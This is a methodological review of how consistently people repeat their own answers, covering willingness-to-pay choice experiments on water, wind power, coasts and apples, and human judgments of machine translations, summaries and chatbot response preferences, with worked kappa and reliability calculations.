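Jorgensen objects to retests because people's preferences can really change for these reasons. He first made this argument with three colleagues in 2004. A retest correlation only measures reliability if preferences have not changed between the two surveys. If a resident of Jutland offers to pay more in the retest because she has learned about rising sea levels, the correlation falls, and the economist mistakes her learning for error. Jorgensen doubts that preferences for public goods are stable enough for the method to be useful.

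His alternative needs only one interview. Economists usually give each respondent one price, chosen at random. Jorgensen would have each respondent answer for every price, in random order and preferably on a scale of how likely they are to pay. The analyst then assumes that a single underlying preference, V, influences all the answers:

answer to question i = constant_i + weight_i × V + error_i

Reliability is the share of the variation in an answer that comes from V. If V and the answers are scaled to have a variance of 1, this is simply the square of the weight. For all the questions combined, it is:

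reliability = (sum of weights)²/((sum of weights)² + sum of error variances)

Adding questions improves reliability because their errors partly cancel out while V does not. In Jorgensen's simulated example, six questions with individual reliabilities from 0.30 to 0.95 have a combined reliability of about 0.90. He recommends at least four questions so that the analyst can also check whether a single V fits the answers.

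Nobody's preferences have time to change during the interview, so the method removes real change from the calculation. But it makes carry-over worse. Someone who has just agreed to pay €80 is unlikely to refuse to pay €40, because they would probably notice the contradiction. A man who has never thought about flood protection might settle on €60 when he reads the first question and answer all six accordingly. His answers would look extremely reliable. A month later he might settle on €20, and his answers would look just as reliable. The method measures how precisely the survey captured what he thought that day, but it cannot show whether he thought the same the day before.

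Jorgensen's objection is a good reason not to treat Loomis's correlation of 0.42 as proof that 58% of the variance was error. The share of error would be smaller if some members of the public changed their minds over the nine months, and larger if some remembered their first answers. The objection matters much less for the results on averages, and an official needs only those to decide whether last decade's figure is still usable.

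The two methods would be more informative together. Suppose the combined score from a six-question survey has a reliability of 0.90 in each of two rounds a year apart, and the scores from the two rounds correlate at 0.60. If the errors in the two rounds are unrelated, the correlation between people's underlying preferences is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Random error within the interview would then explain only a small part of the inconsistency. The rest would come from preferences that differed between the two interviews, because people had changed their minds or worked out a new answer each time.

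## How often do people repeat their answer to an identical choice task?

A choice experiment already consists of a series of tasks, so researchers can easily repeat one a few minutes later. Few people change their preferences about rivers or wind farms in that time, so a different answer is unlikely to reflect a real change, but a matching answer may come from memory.

### Repeating a task within one survey

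Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked Swiss residents about traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals in rivers and lakes. Each task offered two clean-up policies, both of which would raise the household's water bill, and a third option of changing nothing. They showed 250 respondents their first task again, without telling them, as the fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh in the series. About 80% chose the same option both times.

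People remember a task more easily when it is repeated early, and they are more tired when it is repeated late. Agreement was 82% when the repeat came fourth and 75% when it came seventh, but with only about 60 people per position, that difference could easily be due to chance. Repeating the first task may also understate consistency, because people are still learning how the tasks work when they first answer it. Brouwer and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and others (2008) in which 15% of choices were inconsistent at the start and about half as many were inconsistent after 30 repetitions.

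These studies count any change of option as inconsistent. Someone picking at random from three options would repeat their answer a third of the time. In the Swiss survey, chance agreement was closer to 41%, because only 11% of choices were for the status quo and most people were effectively choosing between two policies.

Health surveys often have only two options per task, which raises chance agreement to 50%. *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation* (Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje, 2012) describes a British study by Bryan and others (2000) in which 585 students chose between treatments for knee injuries and immediately answered four of the tasks again. They repeated 86% of their choices, but only 57% of the students repeated all four. If every student had an 86% chance of repeating each answer, 55% would repeat all four (0.86⁴). The mismatches therefore seem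 to have been spread across many students rather than concentrated in a few who weren't paying attention.

The layout of a task also affects consistency. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, made the options identical on some attributes, so respondents had fewer differences to compare. This raised choice consistency by 30%, and adding color coding raised it by more than 60%. These are relative gains, so they can't be compared with the percentages of repeated answers above.

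### Moving the same options around the screen

*Testing the Consistency of Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments* reports a study in which 101 people in Texas chose between artichoke products while a device tracked their eyes. Each of the 12 tasks showed three products and a "no purchase" option in the corners of a screen. The researchers moved the options to different corners in the second round, then returned them to their original corners in the third but changed the order of the tasks. Participants repeated their first-round choice 69% of the time in the second round and 67% of the time in the third. Chance agreement would be 25% if all four options were equally popular.

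The researchers concluded that both position and task order influenced people's choices. But agreement didn't recover when the options went back to their original corners, as it should have if position had caused most of the changes in the second round. Perhaps the new task order was just as disruptive, or participants were tired by then. They looked at the top-left option for an average of 4.6 seconds per task in the first round and 2.5 seconds in the third. The experiment also can't rule out that about a third of the answers would have changed anyway, because it had no round that repeated both the original positions and the original task order.

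The estimates of willingness to pay are similarly mixed. The premium for organic artichokes was $1.99 in the first round, $1.90 after the options moved, and $1.21 after they moved back. However, the estimated value of buying nothing was negative in the first round, positive in the second, and negative again in the third. Participants spent about half a second or less on the bottom-right corner in the first and third rounds, but almost two seconds in the second. "No purchase" was probably in that corner in the original layout, and people may have given that option more attention once it moved.

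### Asking again after weeks or months

Liebe and colleagues ran what they describe as the first such retest in environmental valuation. In 2008, they asked people in central Germany to choose between three programmes for expanding wind power. Programme A cost nothing extra. Programmes B and C restricted the wind farms, for example by keeping them further from homes, and added up to €6 a month to people's electricity bills. Eleven months later, 172 of the respondents answered the same five tasks again and repeated 59% of their choices.

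In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen used real money and a much shorter gap between sessions. They gave 25 people in Copenhagen a 45-kroner voucher and had them choose between bags of apples in 12 tasks. At the end, a volunteer drew one task at random, and everyone bought the bag they had chosen in that task. When the same people came back two weeks later, they repeated 79% of their choices. Few seem to have done this from memory, since 68% didn't know whether they had changed any answers.

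The table compares these studies with other retests. The last column shows kappa calculated as if all options were equally popular, so it adjusts only roughly for the number of options and can differ from the kappa the researchers reported.

| Study | Gap | Options | Same choice | Chance agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and others (knee treatment) | 2 weeks | 2 | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |
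| Ryan and others (care for older people) | 11–60 days | 2 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Mørkbak and Olsen (apples) | 2 weeks | 3 | 79% | 33% | 0.68 |
| Brouwer and colleagues (water) | 6 months | 3 | 63% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Brouwer and colleagues (water) | 2 years | 3 | 59% | 33% | 0.38 |
| Liebe and colleagues (wind power) | 11 months | 3 | 59% | 33% | 0.38 |
| Schaafsma and colleagues (natural areas) | 1 year | 3 | 57% | 33% | 0.36 |
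| *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* (first choice only) | 3 months | 6 | 42% | 17% | 0.30 |

Chance agreement in the apple study was higher than the table suggests because people rarely chose the cheap standard bag. Mørkbak and Olsen put chance agreement at 45%, which gives a kappa of 0.62.

The studies with the highest agreement had short gaps between tests and dealt with things people buy or use themselves. Those with the lowest agreement mostly had longer gaps and dealt with public goods. The studies differ in too many ways to show whether the length of the gap or the type of good matters more. The apple study can't show whether real money made people more consistent, because it had no comparison group choosing without it.

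The Swiss survey is more informative about the effect of time, because it used the same tasks at every interval. On the first task, 20% of people gave a different answer within minutes, 34% after six months and 36% after two years. If preferences had drifted steadily, the two-year figure should have been much higher than the six-month figure. The 20% figure comes from a different group of respondents, though, and may be low because they remembered their earlier answers.

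In the New Zealand coastal study, 387 people completed all three rounds, which were held three months apart. They ranked six combinations of erosion protection and headland development, each with its own cost. Only 29% of options received the same rank in the first two rounds, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The figure was 28% between the second and third rounds, so practice did not make people more consistent. But giving six options exactly the same ranks is difficult, and about half of the ranks differed by no more than one place.

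### Why an unchanged preference can produce different choices

A person's choices can vary even if their preferences stay exactly the same, because the random disturbance in a random-utility model is different on each occasion. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of choosing programme A, 20% of choosing B and 10% of choosing C, and these probabilities never change. The chance that they make the same choice twice is:

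0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

This person has a clear favourite and a fixed preference, yet would repeat their answer slightly less often than the 57% to 59% found in the year-long retests. Liebe and colleagues therefore consider making the identical choice twice too strict a test of reliability.

The strict test also counts all changes equally. In the wind power survey, 40% of the changed answers were switches between programmes B and C, made by respondents who were willing to pay for restrictions both times but changed which ones they preferred. If we compare only whether people chose to pay, agreement rises from 59% to 75%. The agreement expected by chance also rises, from 34% to 54%, so kappa increases only from 0.38 to 0.46.

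People switch most often between options that are close in value, as the model predicts. Mørkbak and Olsen found that people were more likely to choose the same apples again when the estimated difference in value between those apples and the next best option was larger. Brouwer and colleagues also found more repeated choices when the options differed more, but the effect had disappeared after two years.

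Rigby, Burton and Pluske (2015), in *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found something similar using a different measure, entropy, which is highest when a model predicts that all the options are equally likely to be chosen. They surveyed people about food made with stem-cell technology and retested them after six months. Entropy and a measure of respondents' cognitive capability were the two significant predictors of consistency.

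### Changed preferences or a change in scale?

Instead of counting identical choices, researchers can estimate the weights people give to each attribute in the two rounds and compare them. These weights, or utility parameters, have a complication. The model cannot observe the size of the random disturbances, so it fixes their size and adjusts the weights instead:

estimated weight = scale × underlying weight

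The scale is larger when the disturbances are smaller. Suppose the estimated weights in a survey about woodland are −0.10 for each kilometre of distance and −0.05 for each euro of cost. Dividing the distance weight by the cost weight gives a willingness to pay of €2 per kilometre. If people answer more carefully a year later and the disturbances are half as large, the estimated weights double to −0.20 and −0.10, but willingness to pay is still €2 per kilometre because scale cancels out of the ratio.

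Retest agreement does depend on scale. If the disturbances were half as large for the person who chose A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the probabilities would become about 91%, 7% and 2%. The chance of making the same choice twice would rise from 54% to 83%, even though the person's underlying preferences had not changed.

To separate the two kinds of change, researchers fit one model to each round and a third to both rounds together. The combined model uses the same underlying weights for both rounds but allows the scale to differ. If it fits much worse than the separate models, the weights themselves have probably changed. The test statistic is:

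LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of round 1 + log-likelihood of round 2 − log-likelihood of combined model)

For the wind power survey, the test statistic is 2 × (−711.67 − 694.76 + 1,444.13) = 75.4, and about 18 would be significant. A change in scale alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the rounds. Liebe and colleagues also report that the error variance was 14% lower in the retest, and suggest that respondents had learned from the first round. But letting the variance differ between rounds raised the log-likelihood by only 0.18, and significance would require about 1.9, so the evidence for learning is weak.

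The New Zealand study and Schaafsma and colleagues also found that people's weights had changed. Mørkbak and Olsen found no significant change in either weights or scale. In the Swiss survey, weights were stable for the 304 people who took the six-month retest and for the 245 who took the two-year retest. Among the 131 who took both, weights changed significantly over the first six months but not over the full two years.

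Like stable averages, stable weights can hide individual changes that cancel out.

### Does willingness to pay change?

In the wind power survey, estimates of willingness to pay were more stable than individual choices. Only one of the eight estimates changed significantly between rounds. The amount people would pay to keep turbines 1,500 metres from homes instead of 750 metres fell from €1.90 a month in the first round to €0.93 in the second.

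Schaafsma and colleagues found that willingness to pay for individual attributes differed only at the 10% significance level. The total for a whole policy could still differ significantly, because a policy changes several attributes at once and small differences in the same direction add up. The New Zealand researchers point out that changes in average willingness to pay for individual attributes in Schaafsma and colleagues' study ranged from −527% to +160%.

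Large changes can also go undetected in small samples. In the apple study, the premium for red apples rose from 41 to 74 kroner per kilo, but with only 25 people, the change was far from statistically significant. The study's finding that willingness to pay was stable therefore shows little more than that the experiment could not detect a change.

In New Zealand, average willingness to pay for restored dunes went from $88 a year to $32 and then $61 across three survey rounds. Averages for three attributes were compared between rounds, and seven of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference. The ranking of the attributes was more stable. Seawalls came last in every round. Keeping the headland undeveloped came first in the second and third rounds and was a close second to restoring the dunes in the first ($84 against $88). An official could use these results to rank seawalls last,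 but the dollar estimates vary too much to show whether restoring the dunes is worth a $50 tax.

Brouwer and colleagues could compare two ways of measuring willingness to pay, because they followed the choice tasks with an open-ended question about one policy. They concluded that the open-ended answers were stable over two years and the choice-based estimates were not. Their figures for people who took part in all three rounds, in Swiss francs per household per year, were:

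| | First survey | After 6 months | After 2 years | Change over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-based (131 people) | 103 | 77 | 87 | −15% |
| Open-ended (69 people) | 103 | 96 | 84 | −18% |

The open-ended average fell by slightly more, but the change was not significant in this smaller group. The difference between the two methods may therefore come from sample size and the statistical tests rather than from people's preferences. The choice-based estimates also depend heavily on who is in the sample. Over the same six months, willingness to pay rose from 106 to 141 francs among all 304 people who took the retest but fell by a quarter among the 131. This makes the Swiss survey weak evidence that open-ended questions are more reliable.

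Wunsch, Meyerhoff and Rehdanz (2022), in *A test–retest analysis of stated preferences in uncertain times*, surveyed Germans about coastal protection in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and again five months later. Willingness to pay rose for a plan focused on safety and fell for plans focused on recreation or nature. The researchers suggest that people set different priorities in uncertain times. But the survey company could not show respondents the same tasks again, so it is impossible to tell how many individual choices changed.

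### Do consistent people come back?

All the delayed retests include only people who agreed to take part again. Rigby and colleagues found that those who took their retest had been more consistent in the first survey. They warn that retests with high agreement overstate how consistent the population is unless researchers account for this difference.

The New Zealand study found no such pattern between its two retests. People who were inconsistent in the first retest were just as likely to take the second retest as people who were consistent. This check could not include people who had already dropped out, and only 551 of the 1,059 people in the first round completed the second round.

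### Should researchers exclude people who fail?

Some researchers use a repeated task to decide whose answers to keep. They assume that people who change their answer were not paying attention, and remove them from the data.

Someone who prefers the first of two options and chooses it with probability 0.8 each time repeats their answer 68% of the time, as calculated earlier, so they have a 32% chance of failing a single repeat even though they are paying attention. Someone who picks at random has only a 50% chance of failing, so half of the people the test is meant to catch will pass it.

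Suppose a survey has 900 attentive respondents like this one and 100 who answer at random. The test excludes 288 of the attentive respondents and 50 of the random ones. The researchers lose a third of their sample, and the share of random respondents falls only from 10% to 7.6%. Using two repeats and excluding only those who fail both would exclude about 10% of the attentive respondents, but only 25% of the random ones.

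The single repeat catches 50% of random respondents (its sensitivity) and leaves in 68% of attentive ones (its specificity). Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022) studied both properties in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, using four new survey datasets. They also tested dominant tasks, in which one option is better in every respect and choosing the other counts as a failure. How well both kinds of task worked depended on the number of options, the number of test tasks and the type of bad answering they wanted to detect. For example, someone who always picks the option on the left will pass every repeat that keeps the options in the same place.

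Jonker and colleagues compared these tasks with the root likelihood test, which uses all of a person's answers. A model estimates the probability of each choice the person made, and the test takes the geometric mean of those probabilities. If someone's four choices had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8)^(1/4), or about 0.80. Someone answering at random will often make choices with a low estimated probability, which lowers their score. Switching between two nearly equal options has little effect on the score, because the model gives each a probability of about 0.5.

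The repeated and dominant tasks performed considerably worse than the root likelihood test in all but one scenario. They also take up survey space that researchers could use for new tasks. The comparison may have favoured the root likelihood test somewhat, since Jonker and colleagues used a statistical model of people's choices as the benchmark. Still, a test that uses every answer should do better than one that depends on a single pair.

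In 2006, Lancsar and Louviere had already argued against deleting supposedly irrational answers, mainly in response to researchers who removed people for failing dominant tasks. An answer that looks irrational may reflect a valid preference, for instance if the respondent assumes that a very cheap treatment must be poor. Deleting such answers reduces statistical power and can bias the sample, and random-utility models already allow for some inconsistency.

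Rigby and colleagues found that people with lower cognitive capability were more likely to fail a repeat. If this holds elsewhere, excluding everyone who fails would bias the sample against these people, although a policy affects them as much as anyone else. In the Swiss survey, members of environmental organisations were more consistent than other people in two of the three comparisons between rounds. Removing everyone who changed an answer would leave a larger share of environmentalists in the sample, and could make the public look keener on clean water than it is.

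## How consistent with themselves are judges of translations and summaries?

When people ranked the same translations twice within one batch of work, their kappas (agreement corrected for chance) were about 0.55 to 0.77. That is roughly the same as in choice experiments repeated after two weeks, even though translation judgments could be easier to repeat than a price put on a river. Judges have the original text and often a professional translation as well, and some mistakes, such as a missing sentence, are beyond dispute. Over gaps of several months, judges matched their own earlier scores much less often.

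### Ranking five translations at a time

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems every year since 2006. In the 2010 round, annotators ranked five translations of each sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. They worked in batches of 20 screens, with three sentences on each screen. Two screens in every batch repeated earlier ones, with translations from the same five systems (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010, *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*).

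A ranking of five translations contains ten pairwise comparisons, each with three possible verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. (A ranking can't contain circular preferences, so a transitivity check would be useless here.) Annotators repeated their own verdict 75.5% of the time and matched another annotator's 65.8% of the time. If all three verdicts are equally likely, chance agreement is one-third, so kappa is 0.63 for agreement with oneself and 0.49 for agreement between annotators. In 2009, the kappas were 0.56 and 0.32.

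Part of the improvement came from human translations that the organisers had included among the five, which annotators usually ranked first. Without those comparisons, annotators agreed with themselves 73.4% of the time and with each other 62.6% of the time. If everyone had identical tastes but was just as inconsistent, two annotators would still disagree on about 27% of comparisons, compared with the 37% observed. Inconsistency within individuals could therefore account for about 70% of the disagreement between annotators.

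Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, broke the 2010 kappas down by language:

| Translation | Same annotator | Different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| English to German | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Spanish to English | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| English to Spanish | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| French to English | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| English to French | 0.64 | 0.45 |
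| Czech to English | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| English to Czech | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Annotators of French-to-English translations were the most consistent with themselves but among the least consistent with each other, which suggests that each had firmer standards and that these varied more from one annotator to another. Those who judged English-to-German translations agreed with each other almost as well as with themselves. I wouldn't read much into the smaller differences.

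 The English-to-Spanish figure, for example, comes from 519 rankings in all, of which only about 50 would have been planned repeats.

Bojar and colleagues also objected to setting chance agreement at one-third. Each translation gets one of five ranks, so someone clicking at random would produce a tie only a fifth of the time. Real annotators produced even fewer ties, in 16.8% of comparisons. Using the actual share of each outcome raises chance agreement to 37% and lowers the overall self-agreement kappa from 0.63 to 0.61. The correction matters more for individual annotators who call most pairs a tie.

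Annotators also agreed less on long sentences. With the human translations excluded, their agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had 20 words.

### Do trained translators do better?

Many WMT annotators were researchers who build translation systems. In *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, Vela and van Genabith (2015) gave the 2013 English-to-German ranking task to translation students. The researchers' self-agreement kappa had been 0.649, although only 12 of the 38 had judged any sentence twice. Each student received 200 sentences, 10% of them repeats, and the students' self-agreement kappa was 0.745 in a pilot and 0.772 in the main study. Agreement between students was also slightly higher than between researchers, at 0.49 and 0.51 compared with about 0.45.

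The pilot figure is probably too high. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict, which cannot be less than one-third. Ten of the 17 pilot judges have chance figures below that, one as low as 0.095. Raising those ten to one-third lowers the average kappa to about 0.70, much closer to the researchers' result. At least three of the 17 had not finished the task and so had few repeats, but their kappas counted as much as everyone else's.

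Vela and van Genabith describe the differences between the groups as not very pronounced. They suggest that the task required little specialist knowledge because judges had a correct translation in front of them. Most of the students complained that roughly similar translations were very difficult to rank.

### Scoring the same sentences months later

WMT annotators saw the repeats within the same batch, so they may have remembered their first answers. In *Is my Judge a good One?*, Hamon had judges of English-to-French translations repeat their work after four to twelve months, but only three took part. They scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency (whether it was good French) and adequacy (whether it kept the meaning).

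When the three judges scored sentences a second time, they gave the same fluency score to 44%, 44% and 47% of them, and the same adequacy score to 63%, 43% and 56%. Chance agreement was about 27%. Different judges gave the same score to 41% of sentences for fluency and 47% for adequacy, so the three were not much closer to their own earlier scores than to other people's. Most changes were small, though, with between 74% and 97% of second scores within one point of the first. Some judges recognised sentences but couldn't remember how they had scored them.

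The translation systems' average scores were steadier. Each judge's first and second sets of averages correlated at 0.89 to 0.99, although the second scores were generally lower.

Hamon also had the judges redo an earlier set of sentences on a different form. They now rated fluency and adequacy separately instead of together, with only the end points of the scale described instead of every point. This time, the correlations between system averages were only 0.62 to 0.66 for adequacy, and one judge's fluency correlation fell to 0.47. The form may have affected what the judges took quality to mean, as expected under the construction reading. But the sets of sentences also differed, and only the one with the higher correlations included a human translation. If that translation scored far above the machines both times, it would have raised the correlations by itself.

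### Averaging scores from a crowd

In 2013, kappas between different WMT annotators ranged from 0.32 to 0.46 for researchers and from 0.08 to 0.32 for paid crowd workers. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, argued that judges may genuinely disagree, and that averaging many people's scores would be better than demanding the same answer from everyone.

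Their approach, direct assessment, replaced ranking as WMT's official method in 2017. Annotators see one translation at a time and score it on a continuous scale, from 0 to 100 in the WMT version. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had tested ways to check such scores without comparing them with an expert's. In the 2015 study, each set of 100 translations included exact repeats and deliberately damaged versions. A reliable worker should give the repeats similar scores and the damaged versions lower ones. About half the workers failed quality control.

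This use of repeats screens workers, but the main result concerns the crowd. Graham and colleagues collected scores for the same Spanish-to-English translations twice. Single scores from the two collections correlated at only 0.41, while averages of 40 correlated at 0.97. If r is the correlation between single scores and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between averages of N scores should be:

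N × r/(1 + (N − 1) × r)

| Scores averaged | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula fits almost perfectly, but that doesn't mean individual workers were inconsistent. Workers with firm but different standards would produce the same pattern.

### Marking errors before giving a score

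Other methods have annotators mark specific mistakes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error and record its type and severity. A common formula deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper method (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as major or minor and then score the translation from 0 to 100.

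They tested both methods on English-to-German translations and had the same annotators redo the same documents in the same order two months later. The table compares the two rounds, and also compares different groups of annotators. Kendall's tau measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the translations, and Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to the size of the differences.

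| | ESA, same annotators | MQM, same annotators | ESA, different annotators | MQM, different annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Marking some error in the same segment | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |

Annotators using ESA were more consistent with themselves than those using MQM on two of three measures, but less consistent on Kendall's tau. Kocmi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that ESA has higher agreement throughout. The comparison between different annotators is less fair to MQM, because one of the two MQM groups used different software from the other and marked about seven times as many errors.

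The two ESA groups agreed with each other more than annotators agreed with themselves, which is odd but possible if one group was much more reliable than the other. If the retested group had a reliability of 0.40, the attenuation formula implies that the other group would need a reliability of at least 0.58 for the two groups' scores to correlate at 0.48. The annotators' standards may also have shifted over the two months.

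The correlations are low partly because many translations had similar scores, since annotators marked only about one error for every two segments. But annotators also often marked errors in different places the second time. Only 29% of the errors in the MQM retest overlapped between rounds, and only 12% also had the same type and severity.

Some of this inconsistency came from inattention. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, and annotators scored the undamaged version higher only 86% of the time with ESA and 78% with MQM. Even so, both methods ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of systems the same way as WMT's own expert annotations. As with willingness to pay, the averages were much more stable than the individual answers.

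### Revising answers that are still visible

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed finished MQM annotations and deleted, changed or added error marks. They sometimes reviewed their own annotations, but weren't told whose they were reviewing. The ranges below cover Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations, and every figure is a percentage of the errors already marked.

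| | Own annotations | Another translator's | An automatic system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | 48% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| Added | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

The translators could see their first answers and keep them by doing nothing, so this was not an independent retest, and the more than 80% of their own error marks that they kept is not directly comparable with the 29% overlap in the earlier study. To test how much this mattered, Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document per language pair, on words that none of the original annotators had marked. Translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 25% in English-to-German, and one translator left 79%.

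Showing judges their earlier answers also hides some of their inconsistency. When translators revised their own annotations, they added about three to four times as many error marks as they deleted, which suggests that they had missed many errors the first time. They would probably also have missed some errors they had found before if their earlier marks had not been on the screen.

This makes revision a poor measure of reliability but a good way to improve annotations. For English-to-German, agreement between translators on which of two translations was better, or whether the two tied, rose from 57% to as much as 66% when both sets of annotations had been revised.

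### What is missing for summaries

Studies of summaries tend to report agreement between different people, which leaves self-agreement unknown. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had six trained annotators choose the best of five summaries. The average kappa between annotators was 0.59, and it fell to 0.46 with a new interface that let them highlight words and rank as many summaries as they liked. The unfamiliar interface or the harder task could explain the drop. The annotators didn't repeat their judgments, so the study can't show whether individuals became less consistent or their differences in taste became more visible.

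Gooding and colleagues recorded how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting it, which is the closest the study comes to measuring whether annotators are consistent with themselves. These changes were significantly related to how well annotators agreed with each other, and the researchers interpret them as a sign of uncertainty.

The same gap affects the data behind early reward models. Gooding and colleagues report that in Stiennon and others' (2020) work on training models to summarise, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. At one extreme, every labeller could repeat all their own answers, and a reward model given each labeller's identity could in principle predict every label. At the other, the labellers could all have the same probability of choosing each summary, and so repeat only 72% of their answers. The labeller's identity would then not improve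 predictions, and the model's accuracy could be at most 83%.

Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If labellers had chosen at random on every disputed pair, taking a majority would not have raised agreement. On some of those pairs, labellers as a group must therefore have leaned toward one summary, but the increase doesn't show whether each person leaned that way or most people firmly preferred that summary.

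### How often do researchers ask twice?

Researchers in language processing rarely report intra-annotator agreement. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found only 56 papers that did among more than 80,000 in the field's main archive, and more than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Many of the other papers had no need to report it, but 56 is still very few. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out the time between judgments, and most of the rest repeated items in the same session. Two compared different intervals, one ranging from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

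Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, with 16 crowd workers who did the same tasks two weeks apart. It covered four tasks, each with 50 items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed. The last column below shows self-agreement corrected for chance, assuming that each option was equally likely to be chosen.

| Task | Options | Same annotator | Different annotators | Self-agreement beyond chance |
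|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74% | 68% | 0.49 |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69% | 64% | 0.54 |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 3 | 73% | 59% | 0.59 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 81% | 76% | 0.61 |

Sentiment has the lowest raw self-agreement, but it also has three options, and after the correction offensiveness comes last.

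Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to explain why annotators disagree by using both their agreement with each other and their agreement with themselves. If annotators disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item may be subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it may be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and the final classes had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement.

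*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 22 German speakers fluent in English labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. They repeated 74.5% of their own labels (kappa 0.49) and agreed with each other on 64%. By the same calculation as for the WMT rankings, inconsistency within individuals could account for about 70% of the disagreement between them.

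Individual self-agreement ranged from 20% to 92%. With two options, 20% is far below chance, so the person with that score must have reversed most of their answers. Perhaps they confused the two labels, although they passed the attention checks. Without this person, the average would be about 77%.

The second time, annotators saw half of the texts in the other language. They repeated 77% of their labels on these and 72% on texts that stayed in the same language, so remembering the exact wording doesn't seem to have made them more consistent. The majority label was more consistent than individual labels and was the same both times for 88% of texts.

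## How consistent with themselves are people who compare chatbot responses?

Few researchers have checked whether annotators agree with themselves, because most preference datasets never show an annotator the same pair of responses twice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely re-rates the same output. In *Rating Roulette*, a study of AI judges, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) write that existing benchmarks contain no data on human self-agreement.

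Published agreement rates nearly always compare the judgments of different people. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method of generating preference data, three PhD students judged the same 300 pairs of responses and agreed on nearly 80%, above the more usual 60% to 75%. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group judged the responses tied and the other preferred one of them.

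Much higher figures usually describe averages. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, reports reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975, calculated by repeatedly splitting the judgments into random halves and comparing the overall preferences in each half. Overall preferences, like average willingness to pay, can be very stable even if individuals often change their answers.

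### Ten people, three days apart

The most direct retest is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people chose the same response in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons (68%). If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 79%. The real uncertainty is larger because each person made seven or eight comparisons on average, so one inconsistent person could lower the total.

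The figure also depends on how one counts ties, because the 24 changed answers can include changes to "about the same" as well as reversals. In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If ties were as common on the repeat, about 14 of the 24 changes would be ties and only ten would be reversals. Excluding the ties, people would have preferred the same response both times in 51 of 61 cases, or 84%. That is probably too high, since people should be less likely to call a pair a tie when they have already preferred one of the responses.

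The pairs were also atypical, because an AI evaluator looked at 100 of each participant's past queries and picked the 15 where stored memories had changed the response most. Big differences should make a preference easier to repeat, but these were largely differences in how personal the response was, and people may have mixed feelings about that. With the ordinary instructions for using memories, participants preferred the personalised response 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time.

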